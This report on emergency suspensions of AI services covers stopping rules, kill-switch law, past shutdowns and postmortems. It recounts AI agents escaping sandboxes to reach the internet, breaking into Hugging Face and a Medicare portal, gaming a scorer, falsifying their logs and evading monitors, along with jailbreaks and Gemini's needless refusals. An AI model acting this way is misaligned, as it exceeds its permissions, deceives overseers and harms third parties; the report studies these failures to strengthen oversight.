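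AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's Fable 5 jailbreak reporting program, which lets researchers notify other affected companies, but calls for an equivalent for chemical, biological and other kinds of jailbreak. The restriction to cybersecurity may be the most serious gap, since a biological weapon is a stronger reason to suspend a model than most software flaws.

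In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped found, proposed a similar scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It scores the same four qualities from zero to three and gives capability gain the most weight. The group was taking comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the scale before then. Anthropic modeled its version on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. Such a score can help estimate $H$, but the team still has to work out $\Delta p$, which depends on whether anyone is using the jailbreak and how soon a patch will be ready.

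### What false alarms do to readiness

Suppose a service has one real emergency a year, and an alarm checks for it every hour and never misses. If the alarm goes off wrongly in 0.1% of hours, it produces about nine false alarms a year, and about one alarm in ten is real. At a rate of 1%, it produces about 88, and only 1.1% of alarms are real.

By this rule, 1.1% is above the 1% threshold, so the team should stop the service for a day each time the alarm sounds. This would cost about $1.8 billion a year to prevent a $2 billion harm, and customers would leave long before the year was over. The people on call would probably stop trusting the alarm too. O'Brien and colleagues call this alert fatigue, in which staff come to assume that each new alarm is false. The one real emergency would look like the 88 false alarms before it, and staff who had been woken every four days would be slow to respond.

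If an alarm stops the service for only one hour while someone investigates, each false alarm costs about $0.8 million instead of $20 million. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a range of responses, with a low threshold for mild ones, such as filtering answers, and a high threshold for a shutdown. Requiring two independent alarms to agree would cut false alarms from 88 a year to about one. But if each alarm catches 90% of emergencies, the pair catches only 81%, so the two-alarm rule suits a full stop better than the mild measures.

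### Who may act alone

In the 3% scenario above, the security team has concluded by five in the morning that something has hijacked customers' requests. The team leader checks the written plan and shuts the model down without waking the chief executive or head of security for permission. The model itself turns out to be responsible, having used other copies' computing power for a task of its own.

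Suppose stopping a service would avert a 0.5% chance of a $2 billion harm each hour, and an unnecessary three-hour stop would cost $2.5 million. Waiting three hours for an executive to approve the stop would cost $30 million in expected harm. One trained person on duty should therefore be able to stop the service. At Toyota, any production-line worker could pull the "Andon cord" to halt the work.

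An angry employee or a thief with a stolen password could use the emergency switch to take down the service. The developer can limit the damage by alerting several other people the moment anyone uses the switch and having them review the stop within the hour. If they disagree with the stop, they can reverse it together. Google's practice of not blaming individuals for accidents also helps, because an engineer who expects punishment for a needless stop will hesitate to use the switch.

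### Agents that outrun the people on call

In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour, or more than $7 million a minute. An AI agent can do damage at a similar pace. If an agent takes one action a second and the person on call needs ten minutes to react, the agent will have taken 600 actions by then, and a thousand such agents will have taken 600,000.

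For this reason the first stop has to be automatic. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, and nuclear plants shut down automatically when a sensor detects something abnormal. An agent can have similar limits on how much it may spend, how many machines it may contact and how long it may run without a person's approval. When it reaches a limit, it pauses and someone reviews its actions.

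The switch must also work without the agent's cooperation. OpenAI's long-running model tended to look for ways around restrictions, so telling the agent to stop is not enough. The switch has to run on systems that the agent cannot change, and it has to reach every running copy, any helpers the agent has started and any jobs it has scheduled. Withdrawing the agent's passwords is as important as halting its program. If these measures fail, the company that owns the servers can cut off the computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that cloud providers and developers plan for that together.

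An emergency suspension can itself cause harm. If an agent is halted halfway through moving a hospital's records, some of them may be left in neither the old system nor the new one. The harness should therefore log each step so that people can finish the job or undo it.

### Fallbacks, notices and rehearsals

Customers in hospitals or the energy industry need a substitute ready before the emergency, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. An older model from the same developer may share the fault. In the night-time scenario, the company refuses to restore earlier models until it knows whether they would also hijack requests. O'Brien and colleagues would write the requirement for a substitute into contracts. They add that in some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it is safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

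Notices should go first to customers whose users could be harmed, then to businesses, then to everyone else. The first notice needs to explain what has stopped, what still works and when the next update will come. It doesn't need to describe the jailbreak, because the details could help attackers elsewhere, but other developers with similar models should hear about it privately.

Uptime guarantees can pressure a developer to restore a model too early. A one-day suspension uses 33 times the monthly downtime that a 99.9% target allows. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exempting emergencies from these guarantees and agreeing on refunds in advance, so that their cost does not influence the decision.

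A suspension needs rehearsal as much as a rollback does. Staff can suspend one feature for a small share of traffic and time each step, from the alarm to the last answered request. They should check every route to the model, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A good rehearsal also starts unannounced, with one or two managers unreachable.

### Turning the model back on

Unlike a release freeze, a suspension has no end date that anyone can calculate. If the people who decide when it ends lose money while it lasts, they will be tempted to accept a partial repair. O'Brien and colleagues recommend thorough testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors and red teamers, and an extremely high bar for returning any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If nobody can repair the model, the developer should retire it.

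In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, companies including AstraZeneca paused testing when a volunteer fell ill. An independent safety board investigated, and regulators decided whether to accept its advice. The process was slow, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. A developer suspending a model that hundreds of businesses depend on could reduce the delay by naming outside reviewers and giving them access before anything goes wrong.

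The stopping rule applies again on each day of the suspension. Once a filter has cut the averted probability from 2% a day to 0.2%, another day of suspension does more harm than good, and the model can return through the usual staged rollout. A suspension that one engineer ordered should stay in force until others have reviewed it, because a timer could restore service while engineers are still looking for the cause.

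### Who can order a stop by law

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

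The European Commission is unlikely to use this power as a kill switch. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a sequence that runs from requests for information to model evaluation and, at the extreme, withdrawal or recall. Before requesting a measure, officials may open a formal dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission calls technical dialogue its tool of first choice. Christoph also considers the responsible unit too small for its task. This procedure could settle a dispute that lasts months, but if a jailbreak were spreading quickly, the developer would still have to decide whether to suspend the model.

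In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to stop these systems.

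The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, and the agents involved were in an internal test with an unreleased model. The penalty may also be too small to deter the largest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, which is less than a day's revenue for any model that earns over $7.3 billion a year.

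The bill was still in committee in late November. President Trump's executive order of June 2 sets up only voluntary testing and rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Another bill, introduced on November 10, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release but would not provide a way to stop a model already in use. The US government stopped Fable 5 in June using export controls, which Congress did not design for chatbots.

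Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for kill switches in both parties, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican remains president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

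## Emergency suspensions that have been used

Companies have taken AI products offline in emergencies since at least 2016. They mostly did so quickly, but had more trouble noticing the fault and switching off only what had failed.

### Tay, Gemini's pictures of people and Apple's news summaries

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a young American, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within hours, users had it posting racist and sexist messages and praise for Hitler, partly by exploiting a function that made it repeat what they typed. Because the posts were public, users and journalists could follow the failure as it happened. Microsoft took the whole chatbot offline about 16 hours after launch, without a replacement. According to press counts, Tay posted more than 90,000 times, or over 5,000 times an hour.

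Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, blamed a coordinated attack by some users and admitted a critical oversight. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of people and already ran XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with about 40 million users. Lee said Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious users. A week later, Tay briefly came back and flooded its followers with repeated messages. Microsoft said it had activated the bot by accident during testing and took it down for good. The incident showed that a suspension can fail if the systems engineers use for repairs can still reach the public.

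In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people but still let users request other images. Gemini had been making images for about three weeks when users began sharing historical scenes in which people's races were implausible, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google acknowledged the errors on February 21 and paused images of people the next day.

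Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, which suits a request for someone walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Undoing only the tuning would not have fixed the refusals and would have brought back the problem the tuning was meant to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said within days that he hoped to restore the feature in a couple of weeks, but it took six months. When pictures of people returned at the end of August, they came from a new image model, went first to paying users in English, and excluded children and photorealistic images of identifiable people.

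In January 2025, Apple suspended iPhone notification summaries for all news and entertainment apps. The feature condensed several notifications from an app into a single line. In December 2024, the BBC complained that one summary, shown under its name, falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. More false headlines followed, including one that named the winner of a darts championship before the final. In early January, before suspending the summaries, Apple had promised to label them more clearly.

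The change reached the public with a software update on January 27, more than six weeks after the BBC's complaint, and protected only people who installed it. A chatbot's developer can act faster because the model runs on the developer's servers. But Apple had a good substitute, since readers got the publishers' original notifications. Apple restored the feature in September 2025 for people who opted in, with a warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning.

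### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and cited national security authorities without giving details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak.

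CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. The order covered a French engineer working in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris.

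A narrower suspension would have required proof of citizenship from each user of a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a partial suspension possible next time, but collecting passports from ordinary users would also create a new store of sensitive data to protect.

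The company did not publish exactly when access ended, but Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, measured it for his own account with a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting through the API about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and the next attempt, at 9:59, failed. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

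The measurement covers only one account, so other users may have lost access earlier or later. It also doesn't separate the time spent reading the order and deciding what it required from the time spent operating the switch. Willison was commenting on Anthropic's public statement at 9:01 p.m., while Fable 5 still worked for him, so the announcement came at least 58 minutes before his access ended. If a jailbreak had been spreading, attackers would have had about an hour's notice to use it. In that case, it would be better to stop the model first and publish the explanation a few minutes later.

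After the cutoff, the API returned an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working. Chat app users could switch models in seconds, but software written to call Fable 5 without a fallback would fail until its owners changed it.

### The dispute over the danger

Most of what is known about the government's side of the case comes from Anthropic. The company said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it traced the order to the report by Amazon researchers and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had left out.

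Anthropic then tested weaker models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model from Anthropic's cheapest line. If these results are right, the suspension prevented almost no harm from the reported technique, because Opus 4.8 remained available to everyone throughout.

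This answers what the researchers had done, but the government may also have worried about what someone else could do next. A method that gets simple results past the safeguards might get dangerous ones after some refinement. The vulnerabilities in the report were too simple to show whether that was possible, because a weak model and a strong one would both find them. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed none of the cybersecurity abilities unique to Mythos. It also said that before launch the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior. These are good reasons to doubt that a much worse bypass was close, though they do not rule one out.

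The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release a model, since every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The order took effect immediately and stated no reasons, so it met none of these conditions. Anthropic and its partners published their severity scale only in July, so neither side could appeal to a rule that both had accepted before the emergency.

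### How the Claude models came back

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first, when the government approved it for a set of US organizations on June 26. This makes sense because the order concerned who could use a model, and Anthropic already knew who its vetted partners were, while almost anyone could open an account for Fable 5.

For Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government to train a safety classifier to target the behavior in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who kept retrying might still get an answer, but according to Anthropic it might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also increased the number of harmless requests blocked during routine coding and debugging.

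The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that its researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. That supports the decision to let the model return, but makes the original suspension harder to justify, since the old safeguards were in place on June 12.

The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a suspension of more than 18 days. Anthropic restored access worldwide on its own products first and planned to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) confirmed that access was not restricted to the US, although Mythos 5 remained limited to trusted partners.

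Anthropic did not say which steps, if any, the government had required. Along with the return, it promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also planned to have a team watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Without published conditions, another developer that received such an order would not know what it had to fix.

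### OpenAI's pause of tool use

OpenAI's September 2026 pause began with an internal alarm. On September 20, an agent in training was working on a search task that it was supposed to do without internet access. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, Doan reported in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand, long enough for an agent taking one action a second to take 9,000 actions. This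 agent did little harm only because of what it asked for.

OpenAI's safety case for this training setup assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false. The second held for this run, but Mediafax reported that a later review found other agents that had reached outside services by a similar route, and that monitoring had sometimes underrated the severity of those cases. Neither assumption covered the response to an alert, which is where the automatic stop failed.

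By September 25, OpenAI had gone from stopping one run to pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a model to get answers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, described a broader pause on X, saying that all inference for the most capable models had stopped.

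The pause applied to OpenAI's own use of its models, though neither description makes this clear. When it ended, OpenAI spoke of resuming "internal inference". OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6.1 Sol to the public during the pause. Customers therefore kept the models they had, and the pause mainly affected OpenAI's research.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn noted that the latest incident was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger security on August 18. A company's own monitoring can also miss incidents. The same week, the research firm Transluce AI said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

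### What had to be true before training resumed

Unlike the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's pause had published conditions for ending. The company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red teaming. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Doan that the big question was whether OpenAI would apply a quick patch and restart, or find and fix the root cause.

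Besides patching the gap, OpenAI blocked the agent's route at two independent levels, so that either would be enough on its own, and had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research systems. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had kept some internet connections for logging, metrics and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. They also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses.

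OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1, six days after announcing the wider pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days, counting from the incident on September 20. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and it has decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

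OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the decision before it took effect. The company said that its red teaming had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A capable agent may still be able to exploit a route that takes some effort. The day before the disclosure, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

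In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the September pause as part of pacing development to meet the company's safety standards. It also reported that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. These reviews could find a weak safeguard before an agent does. But the pause began only after a model had escaped, so it was more an emergency stop than planned pacing.

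### Five stops compared

In four of the five cases, people outside the company that ran the product noticed the problem first. The same was true when xAI took Grok offline in July 2025. This pattern partly reflects which cases become public. If a company's own alarm catches a fault early and staff switch off a feature for an hour, the status page may list the outage without explaining it, so the true share of suspensions that begin with an outside complaint is probably lower. Still, these were serious failures, and internal checks should have caught more of them.

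Every stop also covered more than the fault. Broad stops are reasonable while the cause is unclear, but in most of these cases the company lacked something specific that a narrower one would have required. The table includes this as its own row:

| | Tay, 2016 | Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Apple's news summaries, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | OpenAI's internal tool use, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
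| What went wrong | Users made it post abuse | Implausible historical scenes and needless refusals | False headlines under publishers' names | Researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Who noticed | Users and journalists | Users | The BBC | Researchers at Amazon | OpenAI's monitoring |
| Who decided | Microsoft | Google | Apple | The US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | OpenAI |
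| What went off | The whole chatbot | All pictures of people | Summaries for all news and entertainment apps | Both models, worldwide | Training and tool use for the most capable models |
| Time to stop | About 16 hours from launch | A day after Google acknowledged the errors | Over six weeks from the BBC's complaint | 4 hours 38 minutes from the order, on one account | About two and a half hours for the first run, up to five days for the rest |
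| What users got instead | Nothing | Pictures without people | The original notifications | Other Claude models | Customers kept the released models |
| What a narrower stop needed | A filter that recognized the abuse | A way to tell which requests called for a range of people | A check of each summary against its source | Proof of each user's nationality | Confidence that there was only one gap |
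| Return | Never, apart from an accident | After six months, with a new model and new limits | After about eight months, by choice and with a warning | After more than 18 days, with a new classifier and the controls lifted | After 11 days, without internet access |

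## Postmortems and incident reports

Once a service is running again, the team writes a postmortem. Google's SRE book includes a sample for an invented Shakespeare search engine that was down for 66 minutes. The sample gives the number of lost queries, lists the underlying causes separately from the event that triggered the outage, and describes how staff detected the fault and fixed it. It also has a timeline and lists of what went well, what went wrong and where the team was lucky. Each follow-up action has an owner and a number in the team's task tracker.

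The timeline shows which part of the response was slow. Suppose a bad release of the price service goes out at 10:00, an alarm sounds at 10:40, the team decides to roll back at 10:45, and correct prices return at 10:50. Detection took 40 of the 50 minutes, so a faster rollback would save little.

The postmortem lists several causes because an outage usually needs more than one. The price service had a defect, a test that didn't cover it and perhaps a canary too small to reveal it. Repairing only the defect would leave the other two in place for the next release. The postmortem also lists lucky breaks. If few people were shopping that morning, the same fault could do far more damage on a Saturday afternoon.

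### Blame and ownership

Google borrowed the blameless postmortem from aviation and medicine. Its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and ask why that information was wrong or why the tools allowed the mistake. The engineer who typed the wrong command is the best witness to what the screen showed her, and this approach frees her to describe it fully.

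Naming a culprit can also end an inquiry too early. xAI blamed one employee for the February 2025 change to Grok's system prompt, but this did not explain why reviewers had missed it. Three months later, another unauthorized change reached the public.

A blameless postmortem can make a deliberate decision look like a process flaw. Decision-makers at OpenAI, for example, had heard testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update and released it anyway. People outside the company also have less reason to accept a blameless account than colleagues, who will help with the repairs. A hospital whose records an agent has copied may reasonably want to know who is accountable.

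Aviation separates honest mistakes from misconduct. Pilots can report their own errors confidentially to a NASA program, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly, but not for deliberate ones. An AI developer could similarly protect engineers who make honest mistakes, while naming a person responsible for every repair and an executive responsible for every decision to accept a risk.

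### Published accounts by AI developers

AI developers have published several accounts that resemble postmortems:

| Account | Size of the harm | Why detection failed | Follow-up actions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o's flattery, May 2025 | No count of people affected | Explained | Six, without owners or dates | None known |
| xAI on Grok, May and July 2025 | The July fault lasted 16 hours | Not explained for May | Three in May, without owners or dates | Anyone can read the published prompts |
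| Anthropic on three faults, September 2025 | Share of requests misrouted, by platform | Explained | Three groups, without owners or dates | None known |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, April 2026 | Dates and models, but no share of users | Explained for each fault | Several, without owners or dates | Tests by users |
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | 41 servers and four private code repositories | Explained, including alarms that staff had not acted on | Four areas, without owners or dates | Partial |

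The companies explain their detection failures fairly well, and Anthropic's 2025 account is the most precise about impact. No company gives an owner or a due date for any repair. They may keep dated lists internally, but publishing dates is feasible, since CrowdStrike did so for several of its fixes after the 2024 outage. Anthropic did offer its customers something immediate in April 2026 by resetting every subscriber's usage limits.

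Outsiders can easily check some promises made in postmortems. In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to describe the known limitations of even small updates. Its October 2026 addendum on GPT-6 Luna, which listed falling health scores, fits that promise. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to testers' impressions is harder to check because outsiders don't see the launch meetings.

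The next incident has often shown whether the fixes promised after an earlier one work. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring, for example, but did not stop Grok quickly when it failed again in July 2025.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack

The most complete set of reports covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face published a postmortem on July 29. On August 26, OpenAI released 37 pages on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research released 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

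OpenAI included evidence against itself. Its timeline shows that staff had several chances to stop the agents:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | An alarm reported a scan of machines on the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
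| July 5 | A server that supplied software to the agents had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alarm reported unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The agents were back on the internet on July 8, one day after the tests resumed. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data.

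Forlini concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is fair for the days of the attack. But the June alarm worked, and the people who answered it understood that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. They judged it safe to continue. OpenAI also acknowledged that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. More alarms would not have changed the decision to continue, but a written rule about which agent behavior requires a halt might have. OpenAI promised to write one.

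The rest of the action plan is harder to assess. It mixes finished work with tools still in development. OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but gave outsiders no way to test this. Forlini noted that the report contained no code, unlike Hugging Face's, and omitted the prompt given to the agents.

Under the plan, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. When another agent later reached the internet, on September 20, OpenAI met the first deadline but missed the second because staff took hours to stop the run.

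### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR and Redwood took no payment.

The main correction by Wijk and colleagues concerned the agents' motive. OpenAI said the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their logs and disqualify cheats. Hiding the solutions better would therefore do little to stop agents that already have them, while removing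 impossible tasks, which the test's creators put at 30% to 40% of the total, would eliminate much of the reason to cheat.

The investigators also examined whether the evidence was reliable, which is usually safe to assume in an ordinary postmortem. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised at least one command by making the log show a different one. These cases were small, obvious experiments, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting its earlier record. Still, anyone who reconstructs an incident from an agent's logs now has to check that the agent hasn't altered them.

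The findings depended on how much data the investigators could access. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion. On the third visit it added 1,196 that matched a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and estimated that their collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They revised the report substantially after each return visit, so a review limited to the planned two days would have been much weaker.

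Even so, the review was narrow:

- OpenAI set the dates it covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The May warnings and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- The investigators did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's planned repairs. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.
- OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information. It removed some context about how the main model was trained, though the investigators said that, apart from what they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.
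- They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

These limits leave the company to judge whether its own repairs work, which is the central question of a postmortem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed the plan, but both are part of OpenAI. METR and Redwood conducted a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the fixes that followed.

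Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and that everyone known to have examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. The National Transportation Safety Board is a precedent from aviation. It investigates crashes and publicly tracks whether each of its recommendations is carried out. The board can't force anyone to adopt a recommendation, but similar tracking for AI incidents would show whether recommended fixes were made, which the AI accounts don't.

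### The Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on July 20, the day it found the connection, and told the public on July 21. It took much longer to tell the Australian government about a different break-in.

On June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and nonpublic data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of old agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10.

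For about 55 days of the 84-day delay, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, which was a monitoring failure. For at least 29 more, it knew but didn't tell the agency, and during that time it published its Hugging Face report.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's statement. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had already shared early findings in the Hugging Face case, posting a first notice on July 21 and adding to it on July 29 and August 26 as it learned more (OpenAI, 2026). An early notice also lets the system's owner fix the vulnerability without knowing everything the agent did.

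The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They saw it about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

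A developer that discovers such a break-in needs a contact that will respond at any hour, such as the national cybersecurity agency, and should follow up if nobody replies. Incident plans usually list these contacts along with the engineers on call.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. The AI Act sets a general duty, and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds deadlines.

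| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| What they must report | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity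 breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Later reports | None required | Under the code, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Who receives them | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

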